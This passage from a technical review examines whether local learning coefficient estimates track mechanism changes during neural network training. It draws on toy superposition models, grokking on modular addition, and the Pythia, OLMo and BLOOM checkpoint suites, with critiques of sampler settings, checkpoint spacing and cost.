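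Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which the correct answers are known. After 50,000 training steps, the estimates at the trained parameters were about as accurate as those at exact minima, so the estimator can be accurate a small distance from a minimum. This is weak evidence about checkpoints from the first few per cent of training, where the slope is much larger.

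The value of t may explain why Hoogland and colleagues avoided the large negative estimates in the MNIST experiment. The small-radius formula multiplies the slope term by t relative to the curvature term, and Cai's t was about 460 times theirs. A low t and a strong pull should make the estimates positive and smooth whether or not they track degeneracy, so stability alone is weak evidence that they do. The defence would be much stronger if the curve kept its peaks and valleys as γ fell and t rose, up to the point where the sampler began to escape. Publishing |g|² at every checkpoint would also help readers see how much of the estimate the slope might account for.

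### Relabelling the data

A more elegant solution is to change the loss so that the checkpoint becomes a minimum. Furman and Lau did this by replacing the correct labels in the dataset with the checkpoint's own outputs. The checkpoint then matches every label, so its loss is zero. The slope there disappears, and there are no parameters with a lower loss for the sampler to move to. For a language model, the new labels would be the checkpoint's probabilities for each possible next token.

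Furman and Lau used the method on deep linear networks that started from small random weights. Such networks learn in steps. The loss falls quickly each time the product of their matrices gains another substantial dimension, and stays almost flat in between. The relabelled estimates rose whenever the loss dropped. Furman and Lau point out that the training loss already showed the same changes in this case.

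The drawback is that training never minimized the relabelled loss. Its LLC measures how precisely the parameters must be set to reproduce what the network currently computes, including its mistakes. This can differ from the LLC of the true loss even very close to the end of training. For example, suppose a network with one parameter outputs w², the correct answer is 0, and the loss is squared error. The true loss is w⁴, and the LLC at its minimum is 1/4. At w = 0.1, the relabelled loss is (w² − 0.01)², which is approximately quadratic near that point and has an LLC of 1/2. The LLC is also 1/2 at every other value of w except zero. The exact relabelled LLC therefore stays at 1/2 throughout training, even as the network approaches a more degenerate solution.

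The linear networks in the experiment have the same property. They had five inputs and five outputs, and the product of random matrices almost always has full rank, even if some of its dimensions are tiny. The exact relabelled LLC is therefore 25/2 = 12.5 at practically every checkpoint. The estimated curve has steps because the sampler runs at a finite temperature, where it cannot distinguish a tiny dimension from a missing one. This estimate is arguably what a developmental researcher wants, but it makes the temperature part of the definition of the quantity being measured.

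Relabelling would support the existing results only if it gave roughly the same stage boundaries as the ordinary loss. The small language model would be a good test case because its checkpoints and sampler settings already exist. If the dip in stage LM3 disappeared after relabelling, the slope would be the most likely cause of the dip.

### An effective data distribution

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) takes the opposite approach, keeping the ordinary loss and arguing that the sampler does not respond to all of it. Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet split the statistical structure of text into "modes", or patterns ranked by strength. In the simplest case, they take a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns. Dropping the weak patterns leaves a simplified distribution,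 which they call the effective true distribution.

Their main result is that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. A checkpoint that has learned the strong patterns but not the weak ones is not at a minimum of the true loss, but it may still be at or near a minimum of the loss for the effective distribution. In that case, the estimate describes a real minimum of a simpler problem, and the loss for the effective distribution would be the other function that Hoogland and colleagues were looking for.

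The inverse temperature determines how small a difference in loss the sampler can detect. The sampler weights parameters by e^(−tx), where t is the inverse temperature and x is the loss, so it hardly distinguishes between losses that differ by much less than 1/t. This threshold is about 0.05 for the language model of Hoogland and colleagues and 0.0001 for Cai's classifiers. Changing the temperature would reveal or hide weaker patterns, so two studies at different temperatures could disagree and both be right, because they would be describing different effective distributions.

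Whether the argument applies to a checkpoint depends on the patterns the network has not yet learned. At step 900, the first stage boundary in the language model, the loss was still going to fall by 2.14, more than 40 times the sampler's resolution, so the unlearned patterns were not weak when taken together. The argument could still hold if each pattern contributed very little to the slope at that point, which is plausible on a plateau. This is less plausible in the middle of a stage, when the network is learning some of the patterns quickly and the slope towards them must be considerable.

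To justify the mid-training estimates, researchers would have to calculate the threshold for an actual checkpoint and show that the unlearned patterns fall below it. They could also test the theory by training a network on data with a few patterns of known strength, predicting the temperature at which each should start to affect the estimate, and varying the temperature to check the predictions.

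## Toy networks with known mechanisms: whether the curve follows the mechanism

An LLC estimate from an unfinished network may not be a true LLC, but it would still be useful if it changed whenever the network's mechanism changed. Researchers can check this in toy networks whose mechanisms they already understand. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* lists the toy model of superposition and deep linear networks among the settings where predicted transitions are easiest to confirm. If the LLC doesn't track changes in mechanism there, it is unlikely to do so in a language model.

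### Six features in two dimensions

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. One version compresses six numbers to two and is trained to restore the original six. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W represents one feature and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, so six arrows show most of what the network has learned.

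In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied this model with only one input active at a time. They proved that the loss has zero slope when the arrows form certain regular polygons. In a pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth feature, whereas in a hexagon it represents all six.

Counting parameters also gives the exact LLC of these two solutions. The network has 18 parameters. Rotating a hexagon doesn't change the output, which leaves 17 directions that affect it and an LLC of 17/2 = 8.5. In a pentagon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 14/2 = 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.048 compared with 0.069 for the pentagon.

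An ideal Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the pentagon when it has little data and the hexagon when it has a lot. The two have equal free energy when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

where n is the number of data points. The solution is n ≈ 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the Bayesian posterior at many values of n, with ten datasets for each, and found the switch between 600 and 700.

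This is a much stricter test than matching a curve to events afterwards, because the theory predicts a number that could have been wrong. The agreement is a little less solid than it looks, though. The 2.75 comes from the prior, which makes the hexagon's larger weights less probable, and the paper describes such constant terms as not well understood. Without this term, the predicted switch would come at about 445. The formulas also seem to contain a mistake. The paper's probability model for the sampling has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the loss in the prediction omits it. With the ½ in both places, the prediction would be about 1,300. The mistake may be only in the write-up, and rerunning the sampler would settle that.

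The pentagon-to-hexagon switch never appeared in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues started their training runs near a square to make transitions easier to observe, and saw changes from one kind of square to another and from squares to pentagons. Seven of 30 seeds produced a transition, and an appendix shows all seven runs. In each, the estimated LLC jumped when the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases", so the curve did follow the packing in these runs. But the precise prediction was for the pentagon-to-hexagon switch, and the link between that switch and the transitions seen in training is still a hypothesis.

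The estimates themselves are rough, even for solutions whose exact LLC is available:

| Arrangement | Exact LLC | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

The estimate of 9.9 is above the theoretical maximum of 9, which is half the number of parameters. The errors range from 0.5 to 1.4, while the pentagon and the hexagon differ by only 1.5. The errors were this large even though Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions, over a hundredfold range, and discarded chains that moved into a lower-loss arrangement. They could not do this during training because they didn't know which arrangement would come next. With fixed settings, the most degenerate squares got negative estimates. Chen and colleagues argue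 that the estimates were still in the right order, which is enough to show the staircase pattern.

In a later forum project, Neubauer and Assis reproduced the results and extended them to inputs with more features active at once. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. Across 60 runs of the toy model, the fitted line sloped up or down depending on the rule for finding transitions in the loss curve, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

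### Twenty seeds of one configuration

In an informal study posted to a forum in 2026, a researcher trained the same kind of network 20 times, changing only the random seed. The study looked at a jump in the effective rank of W, a continuous measure of how many dimensions the weights use, from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the runs had the textbook plateau followed by a jump, and about one in five got stuck in a poor solution. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

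With 20 runs, the true share of textbook runs could be from about 9% to 49%. Chen and colleagues found a similar share, seven out of 30, although they used a different starting point and a different definition of a transition. Anyone who publishes a single clean run of this model is probably showing a minority case. The same worry applies to language models, where repeating runs takes far more compute.

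The study also found that the features emerged early, around step 700, while the jump in rank came late. The LLC reflected the late jump, so using it to date the features would have put their appearance much too late.

The post's most damaging claim is that it falsifies the idea that "drift", the movement of the LLC over training, tracks circuit formation. The researcher varied the sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent from the input. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept only two features, one per dimension, so there was no superposition and no packing transition. Yet the drift was about three times larger than at the standard sparsity of 0.7.

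That conclusion is a fair objection to reading every large movement in an LLC curve as a new circuit. It is less damaging to the theory, which makes no prediction about drift. The theory gives the LLC of a particular solution, and therefore how much the LLC differs between two solutions, such as the difference of 1.5 between a pentagon and a hexagon. Total movement over a run also includes changes that happen while the network leaves its random starting point, where the LLC estimate depends heavily on the slope of the loss.

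The low-sparsity setting isn't a clean control either. A network that learns to represent two features and ignore the rest has still formed some structure. Features are also active 70% of the time in this setting rather than 30%, which makes the loss more than twice as steep for each feature. When the pull towards the checkpoint dominates the sampler, the estimate is roughly proportional to curvature, so the steeper loss alone could account for much of the threefold difference.

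The jump in rank also doesn't match the earlier work. The arrows of any regular polygon use both dimensions equally, so squares, pentagons and hexagons all have an effective rank of exactly 2. The jump therefore can't be a change from one regular polygon to another, and is more likely a lopsided arrangement becoming balanced.

The study is good evidence that runs vary, but weak evidence about what the LLC tracks. A stronger version would measure the LLC just before and after each change of polygon, in every seed, and compare the measured difference with the theoretical one. Runs that stay in one polygon throughout would be the control.

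### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm behind one case of grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly perfect accuracy on the rest. The training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without this or a similar pressure towards smaller weights, the network did not grok.

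The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds by rotating. Starting at 100 and moving 30 steps passes zero and ends at 17, which is 130 − 113. In more detail:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the corresponding sine.
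3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency would work badly, because the neighbouring point on the circle scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network used five frequencies and added the results. Neighbours at one frequency are usually far apart at others, so the correct answer's total is clearly the highest.

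The evidence for this network's mechanism is unusually strong. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues derived two progress measures from this algorithm. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain, so it measures how well the circular algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss when only those frequencies are removed, so on the training pairs it measures how much the network can still do by memorization.

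The measures divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. During circuit formation, the circular algorithm gradually improved while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy rose suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay was removing the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, explains that noise from the memorized solution had interfered with the general one. Anyone using the accuracy curve to date the mechanism would have placed it thousands of steps too late.

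### When the mechanism is unknown or different

These measures are only available in hindsight, as Barez and colleagues note of most progress measures. Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the trained network. Someone watching the run halfway through would have had 56 frequencies to choose from, or about 3.8 million sets of five. They could have guessed which ones mattered from the growth of the embedding, but only if they already knew to look for frequencies.

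Later work reduces this dependence but does not remove it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how features emerge in a two-layer network by a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which random starting weights give some frequencies a head start. If the starting weights can be used to predict which frequencies the network will learn, a researcher could choose which ones to track before training. But this is possible only because researchers have already reverse-engineered many finished networks that do the same task.

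*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) uses two measures that don't require a list of key frequencies. One is how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, and the other is how unevenly each frequency is split between its sine and cosine parts. The first tracks grokking well for modular addition and the second for modular multiplication, so even a small change of task can require a different measure.

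A network may also learn a different algorithm for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the "Clock" and describes an alternative, the "Pizza". A Pizza network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, instead of multiplying sines and cosines to rotate one number by the other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can read the sum from that line. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, and the network needs other frequencies for those pairs.

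Networks similar to those of Nanda and colleagues often learned the Pizza algorithm, sometimes with several imperfect copies running in parallel. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other. Both algorithms place numbers on circles and use a few frequencies, so the restricted loss would probably fall in either case, and a reader could infer from it that a circular solution was forming but not which one.

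*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from several pieces of partial information. Here, each frequency narrows down the possible answers until only one fits them all. Clock and Pizza can share this algorithm and still differ in ways that matter for predicting which pairs a network will get wrong. The shared description may be enough to recognize that a network has stopped memorizing, and a measure based on it would have a better chance of transferring between networks.

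### The LLC during grokking

Estimating the LLC requires none of this knowledge. Cullen and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of their two-layer networks on addition modulo 53, using only the training data and averaging over 100 seeds. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed. This result is impressive because the training loss and training accuracy showed little sign that anything was happening.

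However, a simpler measure, an estimate of the total curvature, followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature began to rise.

The theory doesn't yet explain the fall either. Cullen and colleagues' formula for the memorizing solution gives an LLC of at most pK/2, or 27,136 with p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden neurons. Their formula for the generalizing solution, K(3p − 1)/2, gives 80,896, which would mean a rise. The two figures aren't comparable, though, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights, whereas the estimate varies both layers. They also allow for a lower generalizing value if the trained network uses fewer distinct neurons, but it would have to use only about a third of them to bring that value below the memorizing one.

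Free energy could explain why the network ends up in the generalizing solution, if that solution really has the lower LLC. It cannot explain the delay, which Cullen and colleagues leave to the dynamics of training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory* tried to predict the delay from the change in free energy. Of 500 runs on modular addition, 168 grokked. In those runs the relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation (low R²). The chemical rate law behind the idea depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference between them, and the paper leaves estimating that barrier to future work.

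The LLC also moves in different directions on different tasks. It rises when the toy model starts representing another feature, but falls during grokking. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* likewise reports a fall as attention heads specialize. A new mechanism can raise the LLC by adding constraints to the network, or lower it by replacing a more complicated solution. So someone looking at an unfamiliar run can't tell from a rise or a fall whether useful structure is forming.

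The curve may also fail to separate two mechanisms. In another informal project, a researcher trained one transformer on modular addition and multiplication together, in varying proportions. The network grokked the two operations at different times, so the researcher expected the LLC to fall in two stages. It fell in only one, which began earlier when one operation dominated the data. The training loss had large spikes, so noise may have hidden a second stage. Taken at face value, though, the LLC reflected the network becoming simpler but not what it had learned.

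A progress measure therefore misses any mechanism outside its definition, and a change in the LLC does not identify the mechanism. A natural way to combine them is to use the LLC to choose which checkpoints to examine, then derive a specific measure from what is found there. This would help more with understanding a run afterwards than with predicting its next transition.

Modular addition is a good setting for testing what the LLC tracks, because the circular algorithm forms well before accuracy jumps. The LLC should change during circuit formation if it tracks the formation of the algorithm, or during cleanup if it tracks the removal of memorized material. Cullen and colleagues observed the LLC falling as accuracy rose, which suggests cleanup, but they did not compare it with the restricted loss. Computing the LLC and the restricted loss on the same checkpoints, across many seeds, would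 show which process the LLC follows.

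## The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints: cost, spacing and repeated runs

Toy networks train in minutes, so a researcher who misses a change can retrain the network and save more checkpoints. Researchers can rarely retrain a language model with billions of parameters, and most rely on the checkpoints its developers published.

### What the public suites contain

The Pythia models come in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per run: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step.

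All Pythia sizes saw the same text in the same order, as Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) note in *LensLapse*, which presents a tool for browsing these checkpoints. Researchers can therefore compare sizes at the same step without differences in the data affecting the comparison. But if every size changes at the same step, the cause may be the text just before it. Researchers can check this using the additional runs in *PolyPythias*, for which Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each, with new initial parameters and new data orders.

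The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models on far more text than Pythia. OLMo 2 comes in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 in 7 and 32 billion. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of both in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. They describe OLMo 3's three training stages as language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and long-context extension. The first stage covered 5.9 trillion tokens in 1,413,814 steps, or about 4.2 billion tokens per 1,000 steps.

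The size of OLMo 2's training data is given as 5.9 trillion tokens in one place and 4.05 trillion in another. Depending on which is right, 1,000 training steps used 6.4 or 4.4 billion tokens. Anyone plotting OLMo 2 and Pythia on the same time axis first needs to find out which figure is correct.

### The storage sum

A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints take 1.4 terabytes. To resume training exactly where it stopped, researchers also need the optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and large runs usually keep a more precise copy of the parameter as well. At 4 bytes each, these three values add 12 bytes per parameter.

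| | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, parameters only | 14 GB | 2 TB |
| 100 checkpoints, parameters only | 1.4 TB | 200 TB |
| One checkpoint with optimizer state | 98 GB | 14 TB |
| 100 checkpoints with optimizer state | 9.8 TB | 1.4 PB |

A university group can afford the first column. At that scale, frequent saving is a bigger problem than model size. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their small language model every 10 steps. Over a run as long as Pythia's, that interval would produce 14,300 checkpoints, or 200 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

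Compressing checkpoint files can distort the results. Okada and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate layers to find each layer's top-ranked token. They stored Pythia-70M at different precisions and compared the top tokens with those of the full-precision model. At 2 bytes per parameter, with computation still at full precision, the top token always matched. At 1 byte, agreement in the final layer was 88% or 95% at step 8,000, depending on the compression method, but only 52% or 71% at step 143,000. Using 1-byte files would therefore add a false trend to any curve measured across training, because compression distorts later checkpoints more than earlier ones.

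### The measurement sum

Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to estimate the LLC over one run of their 3.4-million-parameter language model, which had taken about 6 hours to train. The difference makes sense because the sampler took 4,000 steps per checkpoint (20 chains of 200), or 2 million steps across the 500 checkpoints used in most of the analysis, while the training run took 50,000.

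They remark that compute time seems to grow roughly linearly with the number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model is about 2,100 times as large, so at that rate the same procedure would take around 417,000 A100-hours, or 48 years on one processor. This estimate stretches a passing remark about very small models a long way, and even their own figures fit a linear relationship only loosely. The one-layer version of the language model has 8% fewer parameters but took 125 hours with only 6 chains, about twice as long per chain.

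The naive estimate is probably too high, because small models use a processor inefficiently. Training or sampling takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the 200-hour measurement performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 2% of what an A100 can do in that time. Large models can reach 40%, which would reduce the estimate to about 20,000 hours.

But a larger model may also need longer chains. Hitchcock and Hoogland used 50,000 steps per estimate on linear networks with at most 100 million parameters, 12.5 times as many as the 20 short chains combined. With that many steps, the estimates would again take about 250,000 hours.

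Sampling takes less compute relative to training for large models, because the sampler's work does not grow with the amount of training data. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, it processes about 410 million tokens per checkpoint. Measuring 500 checkpoints of their model took 40 times as many tokens as training it. Measuring all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model would take 63 billion tokens, about a fifth of the number used in training. Most people who download the checkpoints would not have enough compute for this, though a laboratory that can train such a model would.

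Researchers can save in several ways, each with its own cost in precision:

- **Fewer chains.** For additional seeds, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains and needed about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's AI chip, compared with 1.5 for training. They don't give the number of chains, but the ratio suggests about one per checkpoint. Going from 20 chains to one makes the random error about 4.5 times as large, and a single chain gives no spread from which to judge it. The evidence that the stages recur across seeds comes from these cheaper estimates. Extra noise might also be why the last stage split in three of the five runs.
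- **Fewer checkpoints.** The cost falls in proportion, but dates become less precise and short events can disappear.
- **Smaller batches.** In the regression model, batch size had a negligible effect over the range tested. But Hoogland and colleagues tie the sampler's temperature to the batch size, so cutting the batch from 100 to 25 would also lower nβ from 21.7 to 7.8, and the sampler would be measuring at a different scale.
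- **Fewer components.** *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures parts of a network, such as single attention heads. This saves less than one might expect, because the whole model still has to run at every step. Holding the other parameters fixed typically avoids about a third of the computation, or more for parts near the output. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so measuring each one separately would cost several hundred times as much as one estimate for the whole model.

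A better sampler may help more than any of these. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned version of SGLD to estimate the LLC of transformers. Each step takes no less compute, but preconditioned samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes in the linear-network tests, so tuning them should take fewer trial runs.

### Events that fall between checkpoints

Researchers can't date a change more precisely than the gap between checkpoints, or tell which of two changes in the same gap came first. They will also miss a change if the quantity returns to its old value before the next checkpoint.

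In the small language model, the LLC dipped during stage LM3, between about 670 million and 870 million tokens. In a Pythia run, those token counts correspond to steps 317 and 415, and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512. If a Pythia model had such a dip at the same point, no published checkpoint would fall inside it.

OLMo 3 has even fewer checkpoints from early training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked the probability that a model gives to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books" and "I love book". In Pythia, the probabilities began to rise before 100 million tokens, or about step 48, and six checkpoints fall between the start of training and that point. The first OLMo 3 checkpoint they could use after the start came at about 4.2 billion tokens. They describe Pythia's learning as three phases and say that OLMo 3 appears to follow the same pattern. However,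 their appendix describes OLMo 2 as having two phases, "similar to OLMo3". The number of phases they could detect depends on which checkpoints the developers released.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied how similarly models represent different languages. Their models included BLOOM, a multilingual family from the BigScience research collaboration. In the 1.1-billion-parameter version, two measures of this similarity jumped between the checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 100,000, one of them from 0.13 to 0.79. Holmström and colleagues call this an abrupt phase transition, but they used no checkpoints in between, and a steady rise over those 90,000 steps would give the same two numbers. The shared gap is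 also only weak evidence that the two measures changed at the same time.

### A changepoint test on 19 checkpoints

Statistical tests for sudden changes have the same limits. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes at every layer of a model to detect linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probes' accuracy across layers, so a high value means a property becomes readable within very few layers. Rahbar computed the index at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and ran an algorithm that divides a series into segments with different averages. Each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints.

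The algorithm found one change in the 410-million-parameter model, at step 256. The average index was 39.57 before it and 66.02 from then on, an increase of 67%. The previous checkpoint was at step 128, so the change could have happened at any point between the two. Because the measurements are so noisy, the change could also have started at the next checkpoint, step 512.

The increase itself is doubtful because it depends almost entirely on one of the ten checkpoints at or after step 256. The index peaked near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely error in the curve fitting. The other nine checkpoints averaged about 40, almost the same as the average before the change. From step 4,000 the index was mostly between 10 and 30, lower than at the start of training.

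The algorithm found no change in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, although the model's index was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and close to zero from step 4,000 onwards. Rahbar suspects fitting errors there too. Whatever the cause, the algorithm isn't a reliable guide to when these models changed, because it found a change in the first series and none in the second.

The choice of checkpoints also limits where the algorithm can place a change. Nine of the 19 checkpoints come from the first 128 steps, less than 0.1% of training. The last three are at steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000, and the algorithm can't divide them further, so it could not place a change after step 32,000, which leaves out more than three quarters of the run. Ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model are now public, each with 154 checkpoints, so it would be easy to repeat the test with better spacing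 and see whether it gives step 256 again.

### Duplicate files in the BLOOM archive

Even a published checkpoint may not be what its label says. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they had collected formed five pairs of byte-identical files:

| BLOOM model | Steps with identical files |
|---|---|
| 560 million parameters | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| 1.7 billion | 1,000 and 10,000 |
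| 1.7 billion | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| 3 billion | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| 7.1 billion | 100,000 and 200,000 |

They could not tell which label in each pair was correct, so they dropped both files. This was safe, but it left the 1.7-billion-parameter model with only four of its eight checkpoints, the earliest at step 50,000.

An undetected duplicate could easily be mistaken for a finding. Two identical files next to each other produce a flat stretch in any curve, and a rule based on plateaus, such as the one for LLC stage boundaries, could mark a boundary there. The pair from the smallest model would be more misleading, because if the file came from step 10,000, the model would seem to lose most of what it had learned by step 500,000 and then recover it.

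Comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, finds exact copies in minutes but misses a file that has the wrong step number and no copy. Checking that the loss on a fixed piece of text changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next would catch some of these mislabeled files, though a real training instability could look much the same.

### The learning-rate schedule

The step size η, also called the learning rate, usually changes during a large training run. In Pythia it rises during a warm-up that ends at about step 2,000, then falls along a cosine curve until the end. The finished model therefore differs from a mid-run checkpoint partly because its weights have settled as the learning rate fell.

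A valley with one parameter, w, and loss L = aw²/2 shows the effect. Each batch contains different data, so the gradient has random noise, with variance σ², and the parameter never settles at the minimum. For small steps, the parameter's variance levels off at about ησ²/(2a), where η is the learning rate, so the loss stays above the minimum by about ησ²/4 on average. Reducing η to a tenth eventually reduces this excess to a tenth, so the loss improves even though the valley has not changed and the network has learned nothing new.

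The LLC estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, so any excess in that loss lowers the estimate. If the excess over all parameters is 0.05, the estimate at nβ = 21.7 can be too low by about 1.1. The bias shrinks as the learning rate falls, which could make the LLC appear to rise late in a run. Hoogland and colleagues kept their language model's learning rate constant, so its stages do not have this problem. Their regression model's learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and fell for the next 250,000, so it peaked during stage LR4.

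Van der Wal and colleagues found direct signs of the learning-rate schedule in Pythia. They trained probes for seven linguistic tasks at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between the probes' directions. The angle was largest around step 2,000 and then declined to about 20 degrees, roughly following the learning rate. They interpret the decline as the model's representations becoming more stable. Part of it may instead occur because smaller updates move the parameters less between checkpoints.

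Researchers can separate settling from learning by briefly continuing training from each mid-run checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to its final value, and then comparing the settled models. This requires extra computation and, ideally, the saved optimizer state.

### Fifty Pythia runs

PolyPythias consists of 45 new runs, nine at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size. The new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints. Both the initial parameters and the batches of text differ between runs, so researchers can't tell which of the two caused a difference in results.

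Most runs of the same size developed in much the same way. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and it began to improve at around step 1,000 at every size. The new runs used different data orders, so the original order cannot have determined this timing. The learning-rate warm-up could have, because all 50 runs used the same schedule. Testing this would require runs with different schedules, rather than more seeds.

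Runs with similar accuracy still disagreed on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs agree on about 63% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because all the models start out choosing the same wrong answers.

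The probes gave very similar curves at different model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that small models are a strong guide to how larger ones develop. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that start near chance, climb over the same few thousand steps and then level off will have a correlation close to 1, even if they differ in the details that matter to a developmental study.

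Two of the 50 runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Van der Wal and colleagues recognised them in three ways:

1. They rescaled each run's final accuracy on four tests relative to the ten runs of the same size, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average.
2. They looked at the training loss. Only these two runs had sudden spikes.
3. They fitted a hidden Markov model with five states to statistics of the weights, following the method of Hu and colleagues. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left the third state early, skipped the fourth and later returned to an earlier state, while their accuracy dropped sharply.

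The accuracy rule is weak with only ten runs, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. Two runs out of ten can't both be more than two standard deviations below the average on the same test. At the limit, both are exactly two below and the other eight are each half a standard deviation above. A third bad run would make detection even harder. The loss spikes and weight statistics are therefore important support for the claim that there were exactly two outliers.

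The weight statistics changed long before accuracy fell, so they might give an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues tested this by counting how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and using the counts to predict its final accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter model, the counts accounted for 99% of the variation between seeds. But a regression on five counts could easily overfit with only ten runs, and most of the variation came from one very bad run. For the 160-million-parameter model, which had no outliers, the counts accounted for 3%. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a bad run at that point would save only 16% of the compute.

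The largest size was also the least regular in its timing, even without the two outliers:

| Parameters | First change of state (mean ± standard deviation) | Third change of state |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 72,000 ± 2,200 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 69,000 ± 2,100 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 58,000 ± 3,300 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 61,000 ± 1,500 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 73,000 ± 20,900 |

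The two outliers are a reason not to extrapolate from the regularity of the small models, but they aren't yet evidence that larger models are less stable in general. If two outliers were distributed at random among the 50 runs, both would be in the largest size about 4% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the irregular timing to future work.

### What one run can establish

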